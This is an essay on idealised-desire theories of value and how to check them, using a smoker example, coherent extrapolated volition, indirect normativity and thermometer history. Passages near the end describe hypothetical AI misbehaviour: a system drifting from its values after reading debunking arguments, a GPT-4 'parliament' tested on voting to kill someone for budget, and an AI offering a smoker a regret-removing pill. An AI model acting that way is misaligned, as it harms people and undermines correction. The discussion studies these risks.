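Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. People can also fail to want what would benefit them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though he would love it.

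In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) deals with such cases by imagining an adviser. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is the same man with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in how he chooses means to his ends. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want himself to want clear liquids, so on Railton's account these are good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus may want different things for himself as he is now. For example, he has no use for more information, which Lonnie badly needs.

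For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the liquids good, not Lonnie-Plus's wish. Lonnie-Plus forms that wish because he knows those facts. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist would give the right probability that an atom will decay, but the laws of physics determine that probability.

Other philosophers set weaker conditions. David Lewis requires that a person fully imagine what an option would be like, and he counts her as valuing it only if she wants to want it. In his example, an addict may desire a drugged haze without valuing it. Bernard Williams requires mainly that a person have no relevant false beliefs. He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix the tonic with petrol he has mistaken for gin.

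### Advice for the smoker

Smoker-Plus would know the smoker's chance of getting each disease, what having it would be like, and how each way of quitting would feel. She might have no craving herself, so we should ask what she would want for the smoker, who does, rather than whether she would smoke. She might want the smoker to try nicotine patches. But if Smoker-Plus foresaw that every attempt to quit would fail after months of misery, she might want the smoker to give up trying.

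Nobody can interview Smoker-Plus, but researchers can collect some of the facts she would know. In 1990 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that smokers put a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer at about 37 in 100, when the scientific estimates he used were between 5 and 10 in 100. Correcting this belief would make smoking look better. But a smoker may also underestimate how hard it will be to stop, and knowing this might have kept her from starting. A theorist who insists on true beliefs therefore can't be sure of getting the answer he wants.

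### Who decides what counts as better?

It is harder to say which other changes would make the smoker a better judge. Removing her craving would help only if craving distorts her judgement, which is part of the dispute. A month of reflection might help her think clearly, or it might give her time to argue herself out of a harmless pleasure. Her conclusion may also depend on whether she spends that month with friends who have quit or with contented smokers.

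Suppose a theorist already thinks that a woman wants to quit. He will tend to regard the conditions in which she would say so as the better ones. If he chooses them for that reason, what she says in them is not evidence for his theory.

*On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with basing value on idealised judgement, a view its writer had been inclined to accept. It concludes that idealised judgement is poorly suited to be an authoritative standard of value unless some strong empirical assumptions hold. One assumption that would help is that every reasonable way of improving a person's judgement leads to the same answer. Researchers could test a small part of this by taking similar groups of smokers and giving one group more facts, another more time and a third different company. If nearly all the smokers reached the same conclusion, the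 theorist's choice of improvement would matter much less.

### Enoch's watch

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument, which starts with the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If whatever your watch showed were automatically the right time, a flat battery wouldn't matter.

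Now suppose that things are good for the smoker because she desires them. If a theorist corrects her desires because they are sometimes for the wrong things, he seems to assume that there were already right things for her to desire. Enoch concludes that these theorists face a dilemma. If they rely on people's actual desires, their theory has absurd results, such as that the doomed marriage is good for the bride. If they idealise the desires, the results improve, but their own theory gives them no reason to do it. Enoch makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value.

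Sobel replies that idealising is meant to give a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will choose or believing that one flavour is the correct one to like. Sobel thinks that if she wants something only because she misunderstands it, then in a sense she doesn't really want it. He adds that full information would be a strange choice for anyone trying to rig the result, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

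This is a good answer about information, but the ice-cream test also shows its limit. The testers keep her equally hungry for every flavour, but they still have to decide how hungry. She may prefer chocolate when she is starving and lemon sorbet after dinner, with an accurate idea of both flavours each time. Similarly, the smoker may know exactly what a cigarette is like, and want one when she is craving but not when she is calm. An accurate forecast gives no reason to prefer either state. Enoch replies to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and remains unpersuaded.

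### Too much to know

In the mid-1990s Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati questioned whether a person could be fully informed. Sobel's example is a woman comparing all the first kisses she might have had. She would have to know what each was like, but after a few of them she could no longer experience one as someone who had never been kissed.

Smoker-Plus has the same difficulty. She would need to know how the first cigarette of the day feels to someone who has depended on cigarettes for twenty years, and how the same morning feels to someone who has never thought about them. Rosati also doubted that the advice would have any authority, because a woman who had absorbed all this might be so different from the smoker that the smoker would have no particular reason to defer to her.

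A defender could let Smoker-Plus live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and remember them all at the end. But once one mind holds all the memories, each may affect the others. Railton takes a more modest approach. We often know how one new fact would change someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A long series of such steps might lead to Lonnie-Plus, if their order made no difference. Railton admits that this is a big "if", and experiments on the order of survey questions give some reason to doubt it. He also admits that giving people information may disturb the desires one is trying to measure.

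For a single decision, a person may not need to know so much. John Stuart Mill proposed relying on the preferences of people who know both options well. Former smokers know what it is like to smoke and to have stopped, and most are presumably glad they stopped. But people who stopped for a year and then started again also know both, and they chose to smoke. To exclude them, someone has to call their choice a relapse, which treats it as a mistake.

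### Are thin conditions neutral?

Perhaps a theorist could avoid these problems by requiring only true beliefs and consistency. Sobel describes a Humean defence of requiring true beliefs. It holds that desires can't be true or false, but beliefs can, and reason can discover which ones are true, so a desire based on true beliefs is as reasonable as a desire can be. Almost anyone could accept this, whatever they think about smoking.

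Requiring true beliefs is fairly neutral, but someone still has to choose how to present the truth to the smoker. A doctor could give her the risk as a percentage or show her a film of an operation on a smoker's lung. Both are accurate, but the film may affect her more. Lewis's requirement that she fully imagine the outcome seems to favour the film, but it also requires her to imagine the pleasure of several thousand cigarettes just as fully, and that is harder to convey on film. Requiring consistency is also neutral but less useful, since it doesn't determine which of two conflicting desires she should give up.

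These conditions can settle some cases, such as a smoker who buys "light" cigarettes only because she thinks they are harmless. But a smoker who is torn despite knowing the facts will probably stay torn under such thin conditions. A stronger condition, such as freedom from craving, might settle her case, but one side of the argument would have good reason to reject it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

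Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealised judgement to the whole of humanity. He wanted a goal for a future AI far more intelligent than people, and he didn't trust its programmers to write down the right moral principles. He proposed that the AI should work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished ...", and had developed further together, and then act where the results agree.

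| Condition | Yudkowsky's illustration | The smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is in box B | She learns the real risks of smoking and her real chance of quitting |
| Thought faster | With an extra week's thought, someone would find a simpler way to reach a banana | She works out a way to quit that she would otherwise have missed |
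| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing | She becomes the non-smoker she says she would like to be |
| Had grown up farther together | The AI should not predict how a person would develop alone in a padded cell | She discusses smoking with other people over many years |
| Extrapolated as we wish | The AI asks whether Fred wants a given desire to count | She decides whether her craving should count |

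Yudkowsky also describes ways the procedure could fail to give an answer. Someone is "muddled" if she would not want a banana once she had one but would complain if she didn't get it, which is much like the smoker's case. "Spread" means that a person could develop in several directions, and nobody can predict which. If there is too much of either, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess. Agreement also depends on more than the number of people, since a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

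Two conditions in the table, being more the people we wished we were and extrapolating as we wish, offer a reply to the charge of circularity because they let people's own wishes help determine what counts as an improvement. Fred himself thinks hatred is a bad reason to kill, so the AI doesn't impose an outside standard when it discounts his hatred. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes better self-control and a greater ability to change oneself among the conditions. If the smoker could permanently switch off her craving and would gladly do so, that would be strong evidence that she doesn't value it.

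But the AI has to ask her at a particular time. If the AI asks when she is calm, she may say that her craving shouldn't count, and the resulting improved self will agree, since it has no craving. If the AI asks during a craving, she may say that nobody who has forgotten what a craving is like should speak for her. The resulting improved self will remember the craving vividly and may also approve of how it became that way. Both selves are stable, and both result from following her wishes.

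Yudkowsky recognises this difficulty. He writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so programmers must start with some definition of what people would want and let the procedure improve it. Different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as people end up somewhere good, but we would need another standard to judge whether they had.

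Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or veto it. Her veto would make this a real check, but she would judge by present values. He points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some things we count as moral progress. If the judge vetoed whatever horrified her, she might prevent a disaster or an improvement, and she would have no sure way to tell which.

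### Leaving it to idealised people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general strategy "indirect normativity." EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012) gave a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. In outline, he imagines a detailed computer model of a person in a simulated environment, with enormous computing power and as much time as the person needs. The AI's goal is to bring about whatever this person eventually decides is best. The AI only has to estimate how the simulation would end, not run it. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

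*extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a post responding to Christiano, objects that he leaves all the hard work to simulated people. It proposes using neuroscience to find out how people make decisions, then improving that decision procedure by its own criteria. This would remove the need for simulated people, but it requires a person's decision procedure to have a single set of criteria for improvement. The smoker may have one set when she is calm and another when she is craving a cigarette.

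In 2018 Armstrong, who had co-written the theorem on planners and rewards, argued that indirect normativity can't serve as a definition of human values. We can already describe ways the procedure might fail. The simulated people might put pressure on one another, become twisted in a way nobody predicted, or fall for an imaginary future that looks wonderful but is dreadful. If we can judge these to be failures without relying on the procedure, he argued, then by "human values" we must mean something other than whatever it produces.

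A reader replied that the simulated people could foresee any failure that anyone else could, and so would prevent it. They could close off part of the process, watch it from outside and correct whatever went wrong. Another reader asked how we could hope to do better if a group of people working on the question in ideal conditions would get it wrong.

Armstrong answered that we could put off almost any problem by leaving it to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these dangers himself, but couldn't be sure that an idealised group would think of them before it changed for the worse. A much larger group would be more likely to include someone who noticed them, but harmful social pressure would also be more likely. When his critic asked why people today should be in a better position, Armstrong replied that we understand the pressures on us now better than those on simulated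 people, and agree more with our present values than with whatever theirs might become. He was willing to leave technical problems to the simulated people, but wanted to deal with the problems about values first.

Armstrong's argument is the counterpart to Enoch's. If the procedure's result is correct by definition, the procedure cannot go wrong, just as a watch could not be wrong if the time were whatever it showed. Anyone who worries that it might go wrong, including the simulated people who monitor it, must have some other idea of what it should produce. His critics have a better case if they treat the procedure as a method for finding out what people value. The simulated people could then catch many errors, such as a calculation mistake or a bully who silences the others. They would be less likely to catch a change that also altered their standards. For example, if they all started taking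 a drug that removed any wish to stop, they would find nothing to correct when they reviewed their own history.

### From "is" to "ought"

Someone could know what the smoker would want under better conditions and still wonder whether it was worth wanting. David Hume remarked in 1740 that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then, without explanation, draw conclusions about what ought to be. "Smoking will shorten her life, so she ought to stop" is an example. The conclusion follows only if we add that she ought to do what makes her life longer, which is another "ought".

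This point about logic doesn't rule out that facts can support moral claims. A thousand thermometer readings don't logically imply a theory of heat either, but they can be good evidence for one. The philosopher A. J. Ayer claimed that ethics differs from science more deeply, because people can argue about moral questions only if they already share some values. Railton replies that the same is true of science. If what a person has reason to believe depends on her goals, no evidence could force someone who doesn't care about accurate beliefs to accept a scientific theory.

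Railton finds a better argument in Hume. Hume thought that if there were moral facts, they would give every rational being a reason to act, whatever that being wanted. Railton accepts that no ordinary fact does this, but denies that moral facts have to. A clever scoundrel can agree that cheating is unjust, fully understand what he is admitting, and still ask what that has to do with him. If Railton is right, evidence could establish that an act is unjust without giving everyone a motive to avoid it. Some readers will feel that a fact people can disregard in this way isn't what they meant by a moral fact, and Railton acknowledges this sort of objection.

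### Can a definition of "good" be tested?

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore offered a way to test definitions of "good". If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it seems a sensible question. Moore thought every definition of "good" in terms of natural facts would fail in the same way. Defining "good" by idealised judgement seems to fail too, because even if Smoker-Plus would want the smoker to carry on smoking, one can still sensibly ask whether that would be good for her.

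Moore's test would also have rejected a true claim about water. Someone who knows the word "water" but has never studied chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. It is, and chemists learned this from experiments, not from the meaning of the word. Moore's argument therefore has little force against a theorist who offers his account of goodness as a discovery. It is a stronger objection to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which treats "what is right" as identical in meaning to the result of extrapolating our decisions. Even so, a complicated definition can be correct without being obvious to everyone who uses the word.

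If "good" is like "water", researchers should be able to investigate it similarly. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed an electric current through water and obtained hydrogen and oxygen. They could start with samples that everyone agreed were water. People agree on some examples of what is good for someone, such as clear liquids for Lonnie, but they disagree about smoking.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further objection in the early 1990s, building on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. People there use "water" to mean their own liquid, so if we say that water is H2O and they say it isn't, we don't really disagree. Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" to praise and advise just as we do, but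 a different natural property guides their use of these words.

Suppose doctors in one community call something good for a patient if she would want it with full information, while doctors in another call it good if it prolongs her life. When a fully informed patient wants to smoke, the first group says that smoking is good for her and the second says it isn't. They seem to disagree about what is good for her. If "good" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things and both could be right. So if they do disagree, "good" doesn't refer to whatever property happens to guide its use, and nobody can discover what it refers to in the way that chemists did with "water".

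One could reply that the doctors disagree about what to advise, which they could do even if their words had different meanings. Relying on intuitions about an imaginary planet is also risky when the question is whether those intuitions are reliable. But a better microscope wouldn't settle the doctors' argument, so a defender of the comparison with water still has to explain what would.

### What each side would accept as a check

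How to check a claim such as "quitting is good for her" depends on what makes the claim true. Realists hold that it is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Constructivists hold that it is true if it would survive a suitable procedure of reflection that starts from people's actual attitudes. Subjectivists hold that its truth depends on her own desires.

| View | A result that would count against the claim | What someone must already accept |
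|---|---|---|
| Realist, of Railton's kind | Smokers who quit are no better off than similar smokers who carry on | Satisfaction and distress are signs of what is good for a person |
| Constructivist | The claim drops out when someone carries out the procedure correctly | This is the right procedure |
| Subjectivist | She still prefers to smoke once she has an accurate idea of both lives | Her preferences in those conditions have authority |

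Railton argues that realism about a person's good requires facts that don't depend on what anyone believes and that can affect us, so that we can learn from our mistakes. A second traveller, Tad, has the same illness as Lonnie but wants clear liquids. He drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays ill. Convincing himself that milk was good for him wouldn't have helped Lonnie, so the two men's beliefs about their good can't explain the difference.

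The equivalent for smokers is to see how people feel after quitting. In 2014 Gemma Taylor and colleagues combined 26 studies and found that people who quit became less anxious and depressed than people who went on smoking. The result could have turned out the other way, and even someone who thinks smokers enjoy cigarettes could accept the data. The finding isn't conclusive, since people whose lives were already improving may have found it easier to quit. Someone who doesn't think mood is a guide to what is good for a person could accept the finding but reject the conclusion that quitting is good for smokers. Realists who believe moral facts have no effects in the natural world can't use this kind of check.

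### Evolutionary debunking

Some philosophers have tried to check moral beliefs by examining where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection was like the pill, because it gave our ancestors whatever values helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

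Joyce and Sharon Street direct this argument at moral beliefs in general. Street thinks it extremely unlikely that values shaped this way would happen to match moral truths that don't depend on us. She concludes that moral truths do depend on our attitudes, which makes her a constructivist. Other debunkers target narrower sets of beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's welfare, and François Jaquet argues that it undermines our preference for our own species.

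Debunking is close to an independent check. Its evidence comes from biology, which people with very different moral views can accept, and that evidence could count against almost any of those views. However, debunking can only remove support for a belief. It can't show that the belief is false. It also relies on the claim that evolution would not have led us towards the truth, which is hard to defend without assuming something about what the truth is.

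In the pill example, an atlas would settle whether baobabs grow in Australia (one species does), but we have no comparable way to check moral beliefs. If someone replies to Street that survival and caring for one's children really are good, and that evolution therefore led us to some true beliefs, she can object that the reply assumes beliefs she has called into question. But if we can't rely on any moral belief, we can't tell how far evolution has led us astray. The narrower arguments depend more explicitly on moral premises. To reject our preference for our own species but keep our concern for strangers' welfare, a debunker has to explain why the origins of one discredit it and the origins of the other don't.

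Dale and Saad think these arguments matter for AI even if they are unsound, because an AI system might change its values after encountering one. Hiding the arguments would probably not work, because a capable system with internet access would find them, or might notice that somebody had hidden them and wonder why. Training a system to accept the good ones is also risky. A system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty might also reject people's special concern for friends and family, which has similar origins.

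Dale and Saad would rather an AI system change its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In their example, the parliament is three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. One might be a utilitarian and another a defender of common-sense morality. A tester would show them invented evidence that people believe premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved, then have them vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. They would not know that the person was imaginary. This version of the parliament would fail the test if all three voted to kill.

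Almost everyone would agree with that verdict, so the proposed test is useful. But the tester would be relying on his belief that it is wrong to kill someone for money, and he would keep that belief however good the evidence about its origins looked.

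## When different measures agree

Every kind of evidence about the smoker depends on an assumption that someone can reject. Her purchases show what she values only if she chooses well, and her statements only if she is sincere and knows what she values. But these assumptions are different, so if her choices, statements, emotions and considered judgements all led to the same conclusion, a critic would have to explain how several unrelated faults had produced the same wrong answer. Such agreement is the main hope for a non-circular check on a theory of values, and something similar worked for temperature.

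### How scientists came to trust thermometers

Scientists couldn't check early thermometers against the true temperature because they had no other way to measure it. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they dealt with this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* and NYU's course notes, *Inventing Temperature*, summarise the history.

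People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to a hand that has been in a hot bath. To do better, scientists needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was an obvious candidate, but in the 1770s even the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and found that the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. At standard pressure, the steam from boiling water turned out to be a steadier reference than the water itself.

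Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points could still disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. To choose between them, scientists had to know which liquid expands evenly as it warms, but to find that out they needed a thermometer they already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a quantity we can't observe from one we can, using a law that connects them, but we can't test the law without already knowing the unobserved quantity.

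De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he thought must reach a temperature exactly halfway between the two. Mercury came closest to the temperatures he calculated for such mixtures. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder, so neither had any reason to accept De Luc's result.

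In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another when their makers varied the details. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. Followers of Dalton and of Haüy could both accept this test, so it was an independent check. It didn't prove that air thermometers were right, since they might all have been wrong in the same way. A thermometer filled with a different gas disagreed with them by almost three degrees at 320°C.

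In the 1830s, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical device and several alcohol thermometers, and got about −40°C from all of them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using a theory of heat engines, and his experiments with James Joule connected this definition to real gas thermometers.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists adopt a standard they can't fully justify, then correct it using what they learn from it. Regnault even used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometer, where an error would hardly matter. NYU reports that Chang thinks the way beliefs support each other is more useful for explaining how knowledge progresses than for justifying it.

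### What carries over to values

| Step in the history of temperature | Closest counterpart for values | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | The smoker's own sense of what she wants | Her sense of what she wants may be part of what she values, whereas nobody's hand is part of the bath |
| Fixed points | Near-certain cases, such as that she doesn't want lung cancer | These cases don't mark the ends of a scale on which smoking falls somewhere in between |
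| Varying the glass or the density of the air | Varying the wording, the order of questions or the interviewer | People dispute which variations are irrelevant |
| Comparing different types of instrument | Comparing choices, statements, emotions and reflection | A measurement can change what the next one finds |
| A theory that explains and corrects the instruments | A theory of how values produce choices and statements | Nobody has one that all sides accept |

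Regnault also relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. So if two thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong. Chang doesn't think logic or experience can prove this principle, but nobody in the argument about thermometers wanted to deny it.

Suppose a smoker says she wants to quit when she is calm and says she doesn't when she is craving. One researcher will conclude that craving distorts her answers, as the wrong glass distorts a thermometer's reading of a bath. Another will conclude that what she values has changed. Everyone could agree that the glass didn't affect the heat of the bath, but the researchers disagree about whether craving affects what she values.

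### Several traits and several methods

Two measures can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed detecting this by measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating all the results. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no such relation. This design tests construct validity more strictly because it looks for low correlations as well as high ones.

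Measures of the same trait by different methods should clearly correlate. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those measures use the same method. And the pattern of correlations between traits should be the same whichever method researchers use. Many tests fail to meet these criteria. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children probably gave the classmates they liked high marks for everything.

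Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, measured Schwartz's values in 230 Chinese speakers, who filled in a questionnaire and then wrote about the principles that guided their lives and the things they wanted to do. A program scored the writing by counting words associated with each value. The table shows the correlations for two of Schwartz's broad groups of values, conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

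| | Conservation (questionnaire) | Self-transcendence (questionnaire) | Conservation (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (questionnaire) | 0.28 | | |
| Conservation (writing) | −0.01 | 0.22 | |
| Self-transcendence (writing) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The highest correlation in the table, 0.68, is between two different groups of values measured from the same writing. If both methods worked well, the correlations between two measures of the same values would be the highest, but they are −0.01 and 0.19. Chen and Ye suggest that the two groups correlate so strongly in the writing because everyday Chinese phrases about honouring one's parents express both respect for tradition and care for others. Counting words is a crude method, so these results may be stronger evidence against it than against the questionnaire. But a researcher who had only the writing might have concluded that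 the two groups of values were nearly the same.

Research on people's appetite for risk compares statements with choices more directly. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) used data from 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, who each spent a day completing 39 measures. Some measures asked how willing they were to take risks, some asked about risky habits, including smoking, and others were tasks, mostly for real money, such as pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. The average correlation between people's stated willingness to take risks and their behavior in the tasks was 0.06. The tasks hardly correlated with one another either (0.08).

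Economists often trust choices over statements because people risk little by saying something untrue. In this study, though, people's statements predicted their risky habits better than their choices in the tasks did. The average correlation was 0.13 for statements and 0.03 for choices. Part of that advantage may exist because people reported both their attitudes and their habits themselves.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average correlation was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. Random error lowers correlations. They estimated a reliability of 0.25 for the tasks and 0.61 for the statements, where 1 would mean no random error. With that much error, the correlation between tasks and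 statements would have been about √(0.25 × 0.61), or 0.39, if both had measured exactly the same thing. The actual correlation was much lower, so they must be measuring partly different things.

People who know each other well agree much better about each other's values. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) found a median correlation of 0.47 between people's ratings of their own broad values and other people's ratings of those values (*A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*). This is encouraging, but a friend has learned much of what he knows about the smoker from what she says. If she is wrong about herself, he may have picked up the same mistake.

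The design also leaves researchers to decide which differences to attribute to the method. Campbell and Fiske noted that one researcher may want to remove a habit of answering that another wants to study as a trait. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, therefore analyse traits and methods in the same way, without assuming that either is noise. If researchers interviewed smokers during cravings and between them, this approach would show how far the answers depended on craving, but the researchers would still have to decide whether to correct for it.

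### How much agreement is worth

Suppose researchers have three measures of whether a smoker wants to quit. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. All three indicate that the smoker wants to quit.

If their errors are independent, an error in one doesn't make an error in another any more likely. The chance that all three are right is then 0.8³, or 0.512, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.008. Since they agree, one of these must have happened, and the probability that she wants to quit is

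0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98.5 per cent

If the measures share all their errors, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 80 per cent. If all three repeat a single reading for only one smoker in ten, the probability is about 95 per cent, and the risk of error is roughly three times what it would be if their errors were independent.

Researchers learn about a smoker's wishes, regrets and considered judgements mostly by asking her, so an error in one could easily appear in the others. A woman who is ashamed of smoking may say she wants to quit, report regret, and condemn her habit when she reflects on it. Suppose all three measures indicate that she wants to quit, her purchases indicate that she doesn't, and each of the four is right 80 per cent of the time. If all the errors are independent, the probability that she wants to quit is 94 per cent. If the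 first three share all their errors, they count as one measure, her purchases cancel it, and the probability is 50 per cent.

The figure of 80 per cent also needs a basis. A doctor can find out how accurate a quick test for an infection is by comparing it with a slower, more reliable one, but nobody has a more reliable test for the smoker's values.

Agreement rates provide some information about accuracy. Two measures agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and each has accuracy *a*, the chance of this is *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is 68 per cent when *a* is 0.8. Researchers who saw every pair of measures agree for 68 per cent of smokers could infer an accuracy of 80 per cent without knowing what any smoker wanted. This also works for three measures that differ in accuracy. If the three pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 per cent of the time, the accuracies are 90,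 80 and 70 per cent.

However, an accuracy of 20 per cent fits the 68 per cent agreement equally well, because measures that are usually wrong agree as often as measures that are usually right. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity when they reversed a planner and its rewards. Most people would be willing to assume that the measures are right more often than not, which excludes the 20 per cent solution.

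The assumption of independence is harder to justify. Suppose that each measure is no better than a coin toss, but that for 36 smokers in every 100 all three measures share the same toss. Each pair will agree for those 36 smokers and for half of the other 64, which makes 68. All three will agree for the same 36 and for a quarter of the other 64, which makes 52. Independent measures that were each right 80 per cent of the time would produce the same figures, so measuring how often they agree for more smokers would not show which explanation is correct. Yet a unanimous answer is 98.5 per cent likely to be right if the measures are independent and 80 per cent accurate, and only 50 per cent likely if they are coin tosses.

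A fourth measure could help distinguish the two explanations, since all four would agree for about 41 smokers in 100 on the first and 44 on the second. But even if the results favoured the first, the researchers would have learned only that all four measures track some common fact about each smoker, and that fact might be whether she wants to seem responsible.

Researchers therefore can't get the 80 per cent from agreement rates alone. They also need evidence about how each measure goes wrong. For example, a wish to please an interviewer can't distort a shop's sales records. Daniels's independence constraint guards against similar double counting among moral beliefs.

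### Unfamiliar conditions

Armstrong argues that even genuine agreement between measures may not last. He imagines a town that has only two kinds of weather, sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are practically interchangeable there, because anyone who knows one of them can work out the rest. But on the first mild, cloudy day, knowing one will no longer be enough to work out the others.

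In ordinary life, people who regret something tend to say so and to avoid doing it again, so regret, statements and choices are roughly interchangeable too. Armstrong expects a powerful AI to put people in conditions where these measures no longer agree. We would want some of those conditions, such as an end to extreme poverty. But suppose the AI offers the smoker a pill that prevents regret. She has always said that she doesn't want to become someone who smokes without minding, but she takes the pill during a craving and never regrets another cigarette. Her lack of regret suggests that all is well, contrary to her past statements. Armstrong thinks we would need a theory of human values to choose between the two.

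He adds that the measures already fail in everyday situations. Some Chicago White Sox players were trying to lose in 1919, so anyone who inferred their goals from the usual aim of baseball would have been wrong. People are good at telling when to distrust a measure, and they largely agree about it, but nobody has written explicit rules for doing so. They still disagree about some important cases. For example, some economists deny that mental illness exists, so they would take choices at face value that a psychiatrist would regard as symptoms.

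Furnaces were far too hot for ordinary thermometers, so scientists needed other ways to measure their heat. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured how much pieces of clay shrank when fired. His critics used air thermometers, or timed how long hot objects took to cool. Chang, as quoted by NYU, judged that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. The critics' measurements turned out to be much more accurate than Wedgwood's.

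The furnace example shows that agreement between measures can be useful in new conditions before anyone has a complete theory, so Armstrong may be asking for too much if he wants the theory first. But scientists checked that the critics' methods agreed at high temperatures, and they could not have assumed this just because the methods agreed in a warm room. Armstrong's argument is most convincing where the measures of a person's values already disagree, as they do for the smoker who took the pill.

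### When there may be nothing to get wrong

One could reply to Armstrong that when the measures disagree, there is no fact about what the person values. Someone offered tea or coffee may have had no preference until she was asked. She happens to picture a large coffee and a small tea, and chooses coffee. If she had pictured them differently, she would have chosen tea. On this view, "what she values" is a convenient summary of how she usually chooses, talks and feels. When these disagree, there is nothing to summarise, so an observer can't be wrong about what she values.

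Physics has cases like this. In a fluorescent lamp that is cool enough to touch, the electrons in the gas have a temperature of thousands of degrees, while the atoms are not much warmer than the room. It makes no sense to ask which is the real temperature of the gas. Scientists might have found that temperature in general was like this. The online discussion *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* describes the possibility of a scale working for one substance and failing for another, in which case scientists would have had to rethink the concept of temperature.

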